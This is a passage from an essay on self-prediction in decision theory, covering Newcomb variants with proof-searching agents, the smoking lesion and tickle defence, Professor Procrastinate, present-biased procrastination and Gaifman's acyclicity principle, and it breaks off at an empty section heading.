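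The agent could then pass the test that take-the-best passes, since it would take the same bill whatever it predicted. That alone doesn't make it choose well, because an agent that always takes the $5 also ignores its predictions. The agent's beliefs other than its self-predictions still have to be accurate enough to show that the $10 is better.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

In the cases so far, the agent gets into trouble by using a prediction it should have ignored. In another case, a version of Newcomb's problem described by Gary Drescher, the agent seems right to use the information once it has it, but would have been better off unable to use it. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it knows roughly how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

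The agent runs the simulation, learns what the predictor has forecast, and then treats the contents of the opaque box as settled. Taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so it takes both. But the predictor can foresee this without a detailed simulation, because it knows the agent will work out the forecast and react this way. So it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent's simulation and the predictor's forecast were both accurate, but a simpler agent that always took only the opaque box would have got $1,000,000.

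*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version, based on a model by Slepnev. It uses two proof systems, Peano Arithmetic (PA) and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that one yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It does the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one box.

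| | Agent's search | Predictor's search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to a fixed length | PA, any length | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, any length | ZFC, up to a fixed length | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent's search is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does by tracing it step by step. ZFC can show that whatever PA proves about the agent is correct. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It has no proof of a payoff above $1,000,000, because such a proof would make ZFC inconsistent. It finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

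In the second case, the predictor's search is the finite one, and the agent's system can trace that search to the end:

1. If the predictor has filled the box, PA can prove that it has. It can therefore prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. This is the first payoff the agent looks for, so it takes both.
2. If the predictor has left the box empty, PA can prove that as well. The agent finds no proof of a larger payoff, then finds that taking both boxes yields $1,000. Again it takes both.
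3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

A commenter on the post noted that the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one might argue that taking both boxes is right. But he still worried that the agent can prove "if I take one box, I get nothing" and can't prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". The agent has treated the forecast as fixed, although it depends on how the agent chooses.

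Good's theorem doesn't cover the simulation, because its proof assumes that the world is the same whether or not the agent receives a signal. Here, the box is empty for the agent that looks and full for the agent that the predictor knows will take one box, so the ability to look costs the first agent $999,000.

### Ignoring as part of the design

Once an agent has run the simulation and learned what is in the box, it won't ignore that knowledge if it chooses the best act available at that point. If the box is full, ignoring this and taking one box gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000. If the box is empty, taking one box gets nothing instead of $1,000. The agent loses $1,000 in both cases by ignoring what it knows. The predictor can also work out that the agent won't ignore it.

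Ignoring self-knowledge helps only if the agent is set up to ignore it before the predictor makes its forecast, and the predictor can tell. For example, the agent could run a program that takes one box whatever the simulation shows, or it could have no way to run the simulation.

Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, instead of simulating the predictor. The predictor would then have a chance to work out what the agent will do. In one variant, for example, the predictor runs the agent's program for a limited number of steps and, if it hasn't finished by then, assumes the agent will take both boxes. If the limit is a million steps, an agent that decides on one box within a thousand steps gets $1,000,000, while an agent that thinks for two million steps gets at most $1,000, however good its reasons. Nobody in the discussion could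 give a general method for deciding how little to think.

The commenter who wanted an agent that may know its own act thought his design could solve the problem without this restriction. If his agent could prove that the predictor's forecast always matches its choice, it would vary the two together. It would compare one-boxing with a full box to two-boxing with an empty box, and take one box. It could do this even if it had already simulated the predictor and knew the forecast, which would be a clear case of ignoring self-knowledge by design. But the agent needs to prove that the forecast matches its choice, and it may also prove that its choice matches things that have nothing to do with it, as in the example of the sub-program that returns 5.

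Another participant thought the problem was unfair. In his view, a predictor should be allowed to respond to what an agent does in each situation, but not to how it decides. Otherwise, for any method, even a ridiculous one, someone could invent a problem that only agents using that method could win. Someone replied that this predictor does respond to what the agent does, because it fills the box for any agent it can prove will take one box, even a stupid one that always does. A world that paid an agent a dollar if its source code was a prime number would be different, because nothing the agent did would affect its reward.

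This reply is convincing if the predictor can identify every agent that takes one box. But a predictor that can follow only simple reasoning may also leave the box empty for an agent that reaches the right choice through complicated reasoning. The reward then depends partly on how easy the agent is to understand.

### Paying not to know

People sometimes refuse free information too, which economists and psychologists call deliberate ignorance. Some of the reasons Trimmer and colleagues discuss have little to do with making better choices. A person whose parent has Huntington's disease may refuse a genetic test because she doesn't want to live with a bad result. Trimmer and colleagues also describe a model by Russell Golman and George Loewenstein in which information draws a person's attention to a subject. If the subject is unpleasant enough to think about, she may be willing to pay to avoid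 the information, and the more unpleasant the subject is, the more she will pay.

Other reasons are closer to the trouble with self-prediction. Trimmer and colleagues point out that someone may be better off without information if they can't stop an automatic process from making them use it badly. The reasoner that draws every consequence of its beliefs is an extreme case, and a person with weak self-control may be a milder one. The marathon runner might prefer not to know that she has kept only 30% of her resolutions if she expects to use the figure as an excuse on the first wet morning. If she could trust herself to ignore it, she would have no reason to avoid it.

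Trimmer and colleagues treat a further reason separately because it involves other people, who may notice when someone obtains information and react. The agent that can simulate its predictor is in this position, although the predictor reacts in advance to what it expects the agent to find out.

If that agent would take one box without the simulation, and the predictor knew this, the agent would gain by paying any amount below $999,000 to lose its ability to simulate. It would be paying to lose information, whereas the buyer in the Adversarial Offer paid $0.20 to lose an option. But the agent would have to pay in view of the predictor, before the forecast was made. An agent that secretly decided not to run the simulation would gain nothing, because the predictor would still expect it to take both boxes and would leave the opaque box empty.

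## Knowledge of one's desires, habits and future choices

Self-knowledge is rarely worth avoiding. Most of it helps people choose, and sometimes even a prediction of the choice they are making does. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, imagines someone deciding between A and B who knows what he wants and how likely each outcome is, and only has to finish the calculation, which he does reliably but slowly. When a friend with the same figures finishes first and tells him, "I know you'll choose A," he stops calculating and chooses A.

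Gaifman finds nothing incoherent in this case, though the man may seem to resemble the robot that does whatever it proves it will do. The man had already decided to take whichever option the calculation favoured, and he uses his friend as a faster calculator. He isn't trying to make his friend's prediction come true. If A is worth 0.37 × 840 = 310.8 and B is worth 0.52 × 590 = 306.8, A is worth more whatever he is about to do. By contrast, the spurious claim that the $10 bill yields nothing was true only because the agent didn't take it.

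But the friend's prediction is useful to him only if she based it on the comparison he was trying to make. If she had made a mistake in the sum and said "B", he would have taken B, and her prediction would still have been correct. So once he relies on her, the fact that she predicted him correctly is no evidence that her arithmetic is right. She might also have said "A" because he usually picks the first option on a list. He would then be following a habit while believing that he was following the calculation.

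Gaifman treats predictions based on habits and inclinations differently. Some people can tell a chick's sex at a glance. Someone hired to sort chicks this way doesn't deliberate about each one, because she has already decided to trust her eye. Gaifman suggests that, similarly, a person who estimates how likely he is to accept a job has handed the decision to a "partner" who acts on feeling and whom he has observed for years.

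This fits a person who is waiting to see how he feels. It is less convincing for Hájek's example of the dean who raises a salary offer, because the candidate is still weighing the extra $10,000 as a reason when she judges that she is now more likely to accept. Gaifman admits that the line between deliberation and intuition is often blurred, and thinks a theorist may draw it somewhat arbitrarily.

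### The tickle defence

Knowing one's desires can also correct a mistake about what one's act is evidence of. In the case discussed in *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a genetic lesion makes people enjoy smoking. In the usual version, the lesion also causes cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that 1,000 people divide up as follows:

| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
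|---|---|---|
| Craving and lesion | 120 | 40 |
| Craving, no lesion | 60 | 20 |
| Lesion, no craving | 0 | 40 |
| Neither | 0 | 720 |

A woman values smoking at 10 and having the lesion at −100. About 67% of the smokers (120 of 180) have the lesion, compared with about 10% of the non-smokers (80 of 820). If she follows evidential decision theory and uses these figures, she values smoking at 10 − 67 = −57 and not smoking at −10, so she gives up a harmless pleasure even though doing so can't change her genes.

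The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that such an agent has overlooked her own desire to smoke, which she knows about and which places her among the 240 people with the craving. In that group, two thirds of both smokers (120 out of 180) and non-smokers (40 out of 60) have the lesion. Smoking is still worth −57, but not smoking is now worth −67, so she smokes. Not smoking had looked better only because most non-smokers lacked the craving.

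In symbols, the defence needs

P(lesion | smoking and craving) = P(lesion | not smoking and craving)

When this holds, the craving "screens off" the lesion from the act. The craving also lets her predict that she is 75% likely to smoke, but the prediction does no harm because neither score depends on it.

The craving is the "tickle" that gives the defence its name. Eells extended the argument to cases without any such feeling. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells assumed a hidden cause can make a rational person do something only by affecting her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, she learns nothing more about the cause from her act. In Newcomb's problem, she would then have no reason to treat taking one box as evidence of the million, so evidential decision theory would recommend taking both, as causal decision theory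 does.

The standard criticism, which Huttegger quotes from David Lewis, is that this works only for an agent who is fully rational and knows herself well. Other people may be unsure how strong their desires are, or something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices. Suppose the lesion also weakens self-control, so that 90% of cravers with the lesion smoke, compared with 50% of cravers without it. Among cravers, 144 of the 184 smokers then have the lesion (78%), but only 16 of the 56 non-smokers do (29%). Smoking is worth −68 and not smoking −29, so under evidential decision theory, the woman should again not smoke, even though she knows about her craving.

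Huttegger answers that every theory of choice idealizes. Causal decision theory, for instance, requires an agent to know how to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses. This reply is fair if the aim is to compare the two theories at their best, but it doesn't help the woman with weak self-control.

Brian Skyrms found a problem even for an agent who can examine her own attitudes. Suppose an evidential decision theorist in Newcomb's problem starts out undecided. Taking one box looks better to her, so she becomes more confident that she will do it. As she learns her own inclinations, her choice becomes weaker evidence about the opaque box. Skyrms assumed that it would stop being evidence only when she was certain what she would do. But the options look equally good to her before that, when taking one box makes the million 0.1 percentage points more likely than taking both does, since 0.001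 × $1,000,000 equals the extra $1,000 from taking both. She then has no reason to change her mind further, and remains almost sure that she will take one box.

Huttegger proposes that she keep examining her beliefs and desires when the options tie. The remaining correlation then fades, and taking both boxes looks better. He accepts that this fails if she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover by reflection.

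*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes agents that can't use the defence. One part of the agent holds its beliefs about the world and has no access to its desires. Another part uses both the beliefs and the desires to score the acts. The agent therefore acts on its desire to smoke but can't use that desire as evidence about the lesion. Rabinowicz described a similar barrier that would stop an agent's predictions of its own act from influencing its choice. In the smoking case, the barrier does harm because it blocks the self-knowledge that would have corrected the agent's estimates.

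### Professor Procrastinate

A prediction of a later choice can be as useful as knowledge of a desire. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the example of Professor Procrastinate famous in a 1986 article. An editor invites him to review a book, and he is the best person to write the review. He has the time and nothing would stop him, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it.

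Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by somebody else is worth 5, and no review is worth 0. If he writes one in five of the reviews he promises, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so declining is better. He should accept only if he is more than 50% likely to follow through.

Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that what he ought to do depends on what he would actually do afterwards. He would not write the review, so he ought to decline. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, which is to accept and write the review. They object that actualism lets him escape a duty by being lazy. Jackson and Pargetter reply in effect that accepting would leave the editor with no review. They agree that he ought to accept *and write*, but deny that he therefore ought to accept.

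White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers what you should decide, given the evidence you have about yourself. In White's main example, it would be best to ring your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her. But you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel if you do, so you send an email instead. White thinks this can be the right choice.

Marušić would call it an evasion to predict what you will say on a phone call when you could decide what to say, because you would be treating the matter as though it weren't up to you. White answers that you can admit you are unable to settle the matter *now*, because you would probably abandon any resolution once you were on the phone, and still accept that you would be responsible for what you said.

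A bad forecast doesn't always justify giving up. White describes a criminal called Green who stands outside a police station, knowing that if he goes in he will probably leave without confessing. A confession may matter so much that he should still go in.

But White agrees with Spohn and Levi that a prediction of the present choice is no reason for or against making it. The professor's record therefore bears on whether he should accept the review, but if he has accepted and is deciding on the last evening whether to start writing, it gives him no reason not to start.

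### Managing a failing and excusing it

Comparing expected values can also support worse behaviour. White imagines that a friend has trusted Pierre with an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he tells it now, while it will make people laugh. Similarly, someone on a diet may eat pizza at lunch because he expects to give up the diet soon anyway.

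As with the phone call, both men have a best plan, a fallback and a likely failure. White's test applies to the reasons for preferring the fallback to the failure. A reason doesn't count if it would also favour the fallback over the best plan, because the person has already judged that better reasons outweigh it. The remaining reasons must be enough to justify the fallback by themselves.

| Best plan | Fallback | Likely failure | Reason for the fallback | Does it count? |
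|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and be kind | Send an email | Ring and be cruel | Avoids hurting your mother | Yes |
| Keep the secret | Tell it now | Tell it later to no benefit | People will laugh | No |
| Keep to the diet | Eat the pizza | Skip the pizza, then give up the diet | The pizza is enjoyable | No |
| Accept and write | Decline | Accept and don't write | Somebody reviews the book | Yes |

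The last row shows the test applied to the professor. He may decline so that the book gets reviewed, but not to have a free evening, since a free evening was also a reason not to write the review. Pierre could pass the test too, if he expected telling the secret later to harm his friend more.

White grants that revealing the secret is better with some benefit than with none. His rule restricts how people may justify a choice, so someone who judges choices only by their results has little reason to accept it. He also notes that the rule would exclude nothing if all reasons came from a single value. It therefore places no limit on an agent that cares only about money.

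White's last example is harder to classify. Patty is giving up smoking again but keeps an almost full pack of cigarettes, because she will probably relapse and the pack would then save her $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, so her reason passes the test. But keeping the pack makes a relapse more likely, so by acting on her prediction she helps to make it true.

Expected utility may be enough to show what is wrong here. If Patty is about 80% likely to relapse, throwing the pack away costs her about $8 on average. If doing so raises her chance of quitting by one percentage point, it is worthwhile as long as quitting is worth more than about $800 to her. White is unsure whether a further rule is needed, but is inclined to think her plan should put the best chance of quitting ahead of saving money if she fails.

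### When foresight helps and when it hurts

The dieter could reason the same way from an accurate prediction. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows that correctly forecasting one's own weakness can lead to giving in sooner. In its model, a person has present-biased preferences. With a bias of 1/2, the person gives full weight to this week and half weight to anything later. When next week arrives, it gets full weight too, so the person's preferences change.

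The person must do something exactly once in the next four weeks. Each week, they can do it or wait, but they can't commit to a later week. "Sophisticated" people know they will still have the bias in later weeks. "Naive" people have the same bias but think they will be free of it in future.

In the first case, the task is to write a report, which means missing that Saturday's film. The films get better each week, so the costs are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it, so only the costs matter. A sophisticated person can work backwards:

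1. In week 4, they have to write the report, at a cost of 13.
2. In week 3, writing it costs 8. Waiting costs 13/2 = 6.5, so they would wait.
3. In week 2, they know that waiting means writing it in week 4, which costs 6.5. Writing it now costs 5, so they would write it.
4. In week 1, writing it costs 3. Waiting means writing it in week 2, which costs 5/2 = 2.5, so they wait.

They write the report in week 2. A naive person waits in week 1 because they plan to write it in week 2, at a discounted cost of 2.5. In week 2, they compare 5 for writing it now with 8/2 = 4 for waiting until week 3, and wait again. In week 3, they compare 8 with 13/2 = 6.5 and wait again. They then have to write it in week 4 and miss the best film.

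In the second case, the person has a coupon for one film, so the same numbers are now rewards. The sophisticated person reasons as follows:

1. In week 4, they would see the film worth 13.
2. In week 3, the film is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6.5, so they would go.
3. In week 2, the film is worth 5. Waiting means going in week 3, which is worth 8/2 = 4, so they would go.
4. In week 1, the film is worth 3. Waiting means going in week 2, which is worth 2.5, so they go.

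People who foresee their own impatience use the coupon on the worst film. The naive person expects to wait for the best one, which they value at 6.5 while it is still in the future. The films in weeks 1 and 2 are worth only 3 and 5, so they wait. In week 3, they give in and see the film worth 8.

| | No bias | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the report | 3 (week 1) | 5 (week 2) | 13 (week 4) |
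| Value of the film | 13 (week 4) | 3 (week 1) | 8 (week 3) |

In both cases, foresight makes waiting look worse, because the person knows they won't use the extra time as they would like. Foresight therefore counteracts the bias with the report, which they are tempted to put off, but reinforces it with the coupon, which they are tempted to use at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this model a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive person with the same bias.

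Even a small bias can lead to a large loss over a long enough period. Suppose later rewards get 90% of full weight instead of half, and a reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week for 30 weeks. Waiting one week is always worth slightly less than taking the reward now, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. A sophisticated person reasons backward from the last week and takes the reward of 1 in the first week. A naive person waits until week 29 and gets about 14.4. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that some uncertainty about one's future bias might weaken this backward reasoning, but they don't think it would remove the problem.

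Good's theorem, that free information can't be expected to hurt, doesn't apply to the film-goer, because their later choices follow different preferences. Ignoring the forecast only in week 1 wouldn't help the sophisticated person, because they would then see the film worth 5 in week 2, which they value at only 2.5 in week 1. If they ignored it in both weeks, they would see the film worth 8 in week 3, which they value at 4 in week 1 and so prefer to going at once. But in week 2 they value that film at 4 and the one then showing at 5, so they have no reason to keep ignoring the forecast. The naive person waits because they falsely believe they will hold out until week 4.

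Sophisticated people could solve the problem without a false belief if they had a way to bind themselves. In week 1, a sophisticated person values a guaranteed ticket for the last film at 6.5, so they would give up as much as 3.5 in immediate pleasure to prevent themselves from using the coupon earlier. They would then gain from their foresight, because a naive person would see no need to commit and would still end up with the film worth 8.

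## Keeping the choice out of its own reasons

A prediction of a later choice can be a good reason for acting now, but Levi, Spohn and White all deny that a prediction of the present choice can be. Gaifman derives this difference from a general principle about reasons, which he models on how logicians handle sentences that refer to themselves.

The best-known example is the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. To find out whether a sentence about another sentence is true, we have to look at that other sentence. The liar sentence is about itself, so we never reach anything that could settle whether it is true. "This sentence is true" has the same problem, although it leads to no contradiction. Gaifman thinks a choice can go wrong in the way each of these sentences does.

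### The Irrational Man

His first puzzle is about a man called Adam, who may take either one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr Z, who reasons perfectly and whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a $100 bonus if Adam acts irrationally.

Without the promise, Adam should take both boxes. Taking one box therefore looks like the irrational act that would earn the bonus and bring his total to $110. But if he takes one box because he expects $110, he is acting rationally and gets only $10. He might then take both boxes as the new "irrational" act, but if he does so because he expects $120, he is again acting rationally. Whatever he does, he will immediately think the other choice was better.

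Koons (1992), in the *Introduction* to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, gives a sharper version. Box A is empty, box B contains $100, and the bonus for an irrational choice is $1,000. If taking box A is irrational, it pays $900 more than taking box B, so it is rational. If taking box A is not irrational, it pays nothing, so it is irrational.

Gaifman's solution is for Adam to leave the promise out of his deliberation and take both boxes for $20. The promise is still meaningful, because once Adam has acted, anyone who knows his reasons can judge whether he acted irrationally. If he took one box on a whim, Mr Z owes him $100. But Adam can't use the promise as a reason, because whether he earns the bonus depends on the reason he acts for. He may object that taking one box would now be irrational and so would earn the bonus. But he would then be reasoning from the promise again,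 and the loop would start again.

An impulsive person could therefore end up with $110 while Adam gets $20. This doesn't show that Adam chose badly, because he can't get the bonus by trying to. Like the troll on the bridge, Mr Z responds to why someone acts as well as what they do.

In a companion puzzle, Mr Z offers the $100 for acting *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take both. If the second box, which holds $10, were locked and a locksmith charged $11 to open it, paying him would be irrational and Adam would lose the bonus.

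### What the principle allows

Gaifman puts every deliberate choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R". Under his acyclicity principle, R may refer to A and the other available acts, but not, directly or indirectly, to the agent's choosing among them. R may still refer to the agent's past and future choices and to other people's choices. Professor Procrastinate can therefore decline the review because he expects not to write it later.

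Rewards can show the difference between an act and the choice to perform it. If Mr Z pays Adam $100 for making A true, Adam has an ordinary reason to do so. Suppose instead that Mr Z pays him for *choosing* to make A true, and can read Adam's intentions with a device clamped to Adam's head. Gaifman thinks Adam then has nothing to attempt, because he can't try to have an intention merely in order to have it.

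Gaifman makes one exception, which he calls signalling. Someone may meet a friend at the airport, although she could easily get home alone, because he wants her to know that he chose to come. His choice is part of his reason, but only as something she will come to believe. Signalling also covers avoiding an act because another person would take the choice as hostile.

Gaifman sees no point in signalling to oneself. He treats the woman in Godard's film *Breathless*, who turns her lover over to the police to convince herself that she doesn't love him, as if she were two people. Under his exception, Bob, who enjoys defying predictions, may act to surprise somebody else but not to defy his own prediction. On the view in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Bob makes no mistake in taking either into account.

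### Cassandra's warning

Gaifman's other main puzzle is about a loan and involves no strange bonus. Eve's friend Clive asks her to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who is good at predicting how people will behave. Cassandra warns her that Clive probably won't keep his promise, and predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

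| If Eve lends the money | Value to Eve | Eve's own probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive returns it with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive returns it without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clive doesn't return it | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Refusing is worth 0. By Eve's own probabilities, lending is worth 8.9, and by Cassandra's it is worth −3.3. Eve combines the two opinions, giving Cassandra a weight that depends on how often her predictions have come true. The reasoning then goes round in a circle:

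1. Cassandra's record earns her a weight of 0.8. Lending is worth 0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86, so Eve should refuse.
2. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's prediction about her is false. This lowers Cassandra's weight to, say, 0.7. Lending is now worth 0.3 × 8.9 + 0.7 × (−3.3) = 0.36, so Eve should lend.
3. If Eve lends, the prediction is true and Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8. Lending is again worth less than 0, so Eve should refuse.

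A cruder method has the same problem. Suppose Eve follows anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, and Cassandra no longer counts as an expert. If Eve lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89%.

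Gaifman removes the circularity by excluding Cassandra's prediction about Eve. Eve can't let an expert guide her choice and also use that choice as evidence of how good the expert is. The weight Eve gives Cassandra therefore stays at 0.8, and Eve refuses. The failed prediction will count when Eve next assesses Cassandra's record.

Eve could reach this sensible answer without the rule. An evidential decision theorist values lending by the beliefs she would have if she lent. If a successful prediction raised Cassandra's weight to 0.82, lending would be worth about −1.10, so she would refuse. The circle arises only when Eve values lending by the beliefs she would have after refusing. A causal decision theorist does this when she becomes sure she will refuse, as the man in Damascus does when he becomes sure of his destination.

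The rule also has an awkward consequence if Clive asks again the next day. Eve's refusal is then a past choice, so she may count it against Cassandra. With Cassandra's weight at 0.7, Eve should lend. She has learned that Cassandra can be wrong about her, but when she first refused, she could have foreseen learning this.

The case for the rule is stronger when there is no paradox. Gaifman imagines an adviser called Jonah who adds, "And I know you'll take my advice." Suppose Jonah gives the same probabilities as Cassandra, but Eve gives him a weight of only 0.7 because of his record. Lending is worth 0.36, so she should lend. But refusing would make Jonah's second prediction true. If that raised his weight to 0.75, lending would be worth −0.25, and refusing would look right.

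Either choice would then support itself, and Jonah's boast could tip Eve towards refusing, although it has no bearing on whether Clive will repay her. Without the boast, only the comparison that matters remains. Looking for a contradiction would not have revealed the problem.

### From reasons to act probabilities

An estimate of how likely one is to choose A refers to the choice of A, so the acyclicity principle rules it out as a reason for making that choice. The principle thus supports Spohn's and Levi's ban on act probabilities. Liu and Price note that Gaifman objects to these probabilities because they involve a circle, whereas much of the earlier argument was about bets.

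Gaifman's ban is also milder than Levi's. He considers it harmless for an agent to have act probabilities as long as they don't affect the deliberation, and he agrees with Spohn that they usually don't.

But an agent can rely on a self-prediction without stating an act probability. Suppose Eve is 60% sure that Cassandra is a first-rate judge of people, and would be 75% sure if Eve lent the money and 30% sure if Eve refused. As with the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, these figures determine how likely Eve thinks she is to lend, in this case about 67%. If she used her opinion of Cassandra to decide, she would be using information about her own choice.

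Gaifman therefore adds another condition. An agent first decides which events its choice has no bearing on, which he calls "given-world events". It must then treat its acts as probabilistically independent of those events, so that supposing one act or another doesn't change how likely the events are. Eve's choice has no bearing on how well Cassandra judges people, so Eve must be equally confident in Cassandra's judgment whether she supposes that she lends or refuses.

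This restricts what Eve may infer. Normally, each success makes it more likely that Cassandra's next prediction will also succeed. Gaifman requires Eve not to apply this reasoning to the prediction about her present choice, even if she thinks Cassandra made it just as carefully.

### Impulses and coin tosses

People can predict what they will do when they let a coin decide, which seems to conflict with the ban. Gaifman answers that they made their choice when they decided to toss the coin, and that acting on the result only carries it out. If Cassandra predicts that Eve's coin will land heads, Eve may suspect that the coin is biased and use another, but no paradox arises.

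He extends this to choosing on impulse. Eve may decide to follow her impulse, and then estimate what it will be. She can also hold a lottery in her head by thinking of two different numbers between 1 and 100, dividing one by the other, and adding the first two decimal digits of the result. If the sum is divisible by three, she does the act. She can expect to do it about a third of the time without predicting a deliberate choice.

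This answer works for how the coin lands, which Eve doesn't control. But once it has landed, she still has to act on the result. If she sees heads and starts to wonder whether to follow it, she faces a new choice, and an estimate of what she will do is again a prediction of a choice she is now making.

Impulses are harder to treat this way, because the person may never decide to follow them. If a theorist could redescribe any predicted choice as carrying out an earlier one, the ban could have no counterexamples. A less arbitrary test would be whether a new reason could still change what the person does. Learning that Clive has a gambling debt can't change how Eve's coin lands, but it might well stop her from following her heart.

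### "I will cooperate" and "if I cooperate"

Gaifman's principle lets reasons mention acts, so an agent can still consider what would happen if it did A. Nesov's diagonal rule makes a similar distinction for programs. It blocks unconditional self-predictions such as "I will cooperate" until the program has chosen, but allows conditional ones such as "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate".

The prisoner's dilemma shows why conditional predictions are worth keeping. With the payoffs that Gaifman uses, the agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

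| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| Agent defects | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever its opponent does. But suppose the agent can prove that the opponent will cooperate if the agent cooperates and defect if the agent defects. It then compares the 10 it gets from mutual cooperation with the 1 it gets from mutual defection, and cooperates.

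Suppose that before choosing, the agent proves that it will cooperate, and infers that its opponent will too. If it treats the opponent's cooperation as settled, it compares 10 for cooperating with 11 for defecting and defects, so what it proved was false. If it relies on material conditionals instead, it can prove "if I defect, I get X" for any payoff X, because it knows that it won't defect. Either way, the unconditional prediction undermines the comparison that led the agent to cooperate. Nesov warns against making agents unpredictable in every way, because each player needs to work out how the other will respond.

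Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, gives a general reason why conditional predictions are safe. He describes a guest in an Italian hotel who wants a hot shower. The right tap has a "c" on it, which the guest takes to mean "cold", so he believes that he will get hot water if he turns on the left one. (In fact, the letter stands for *caldo*, or "hot".)

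If his belief is a material conditional, it is automatically true in every case where he turns on the right tap. But he also thinks he might turn on the left tap, and in every case he considers where he does, the water is hot. The conditional therefore expresses what he expects from the left tap. If he were certain that he would turn on the right tap, he would have no left-tap cases to consider, and he would also have to accept that if he turns on the left tap, the water will be cold.

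So Bonanno assumes that a deliberating agent thinks it might do any of the available acts. The agent can then use material conditionals instead of a more complicated theory of "what if". Its beliefs can still be false, as in the case of the guest who gets a cold shower. The assumption also means that an agent can't know in advance that its choice will be rational. Adam, for example, can't infer that he won't get the bonus from the premise that he will choose rationally.

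### Cooperating with someone similar

Players who can't read each other's code need another way to connect their choices. Douglas Hofstadter argued that two rational players in the same position must choose alike, so both will cooperate or both will defect. On this argument, each should cooperate, since mutual cooperation brings each player 10 and mutual defection brings 1. Gaifman rejects this as circular, because only the assumption that both choose rationally links the two acts. The argument can also support defection, because if a player concludes from it that the other will cooperate, defecting would bring 11 instead of 10.

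He makes the same objection to identical twins who expect to choose alike because they reason alike. But he allows a player to rely on other evidence that their acts will match, provided it isn't about their reasoning. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected utility if the chance that the other player cooperates if the first cooperates and the chance that they defect if the first defects average more than 55%.

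David Lewis thought that fairly similar players could easily be predictable enough when there is more to gain from cooperating. Gaifman replies that similarity doesn't make two acts depend on each other. If someone tosses two identical coins in separate rooms many times, each will land heads about as often as the other, but we expect their tosses to match only half the time.

This is a good reply for people whose choices vary by chance, but it doesn't apply to two deterministic copies of a program with the same input, because their outputs always match. A copy can infer this from the code without mentioning anyone's reasons, so Gaifman's principle seems to let it cooperate. *AI cooperation in practice* examines whether even very different programs could cooperate by searching for proofs, whereas an earlier method relied on symmetry between the programs.

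### Recognizing an indirect reference

The argument about copies resembles the argument about twins, so we need a way to tell them apart when applying the principle. Gaifman's test is whether one can restate a reason without mentioning the act of choosing. Adam can't do this with his argument for taking one box, because the bonus depends on whether he *chooses* irrationally. The copies can restate their reason as "we run the same code," which doesn't mention choosing.

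But a reason can also depend on the choice without mentioning it. For example, the agent may believe "if I take the $10, I get nothing" because it inferred this from the fact that it will take the $5. To apply the principle, the agent therefore has to keep track of where its beliefs came from.

An agent with a complete record of its inferences may still fail to notice that it is relying on a prediction of its own choice, if it doesn't realize the prediction is about itself. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one from a university in Leeds, and reads a report predicting that an unnamed candidate will probably turn Leeds down. She takes this as a sign that the job is bad and decides against it. If she is that candidate, she has used a prediction of her own choice as a reason, but she couldn't tell this from her reasoning.

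Hájek uses such cases against the ban on act probabilities. If someone knows that she is one of two people but not which, she can be sure of obeying the ban only by having no opinion about what either will choose, even if she is 99.9% sure which one she is. Liu and Price reply to a related case, in which a person predicts what somebody will do and then discovers that it is herself. They compare her to their Miss Marple, who discovers that the butler is a man she once noticed in a hat shop. Marple immediately reconsiders her opinion of that man, and the woman likewise reconsiders her prediction. The comparison makes the sudden change less odd, but it doesn't show how the woman could obey the ban before she makes the discovery.

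### Which facts to keep open

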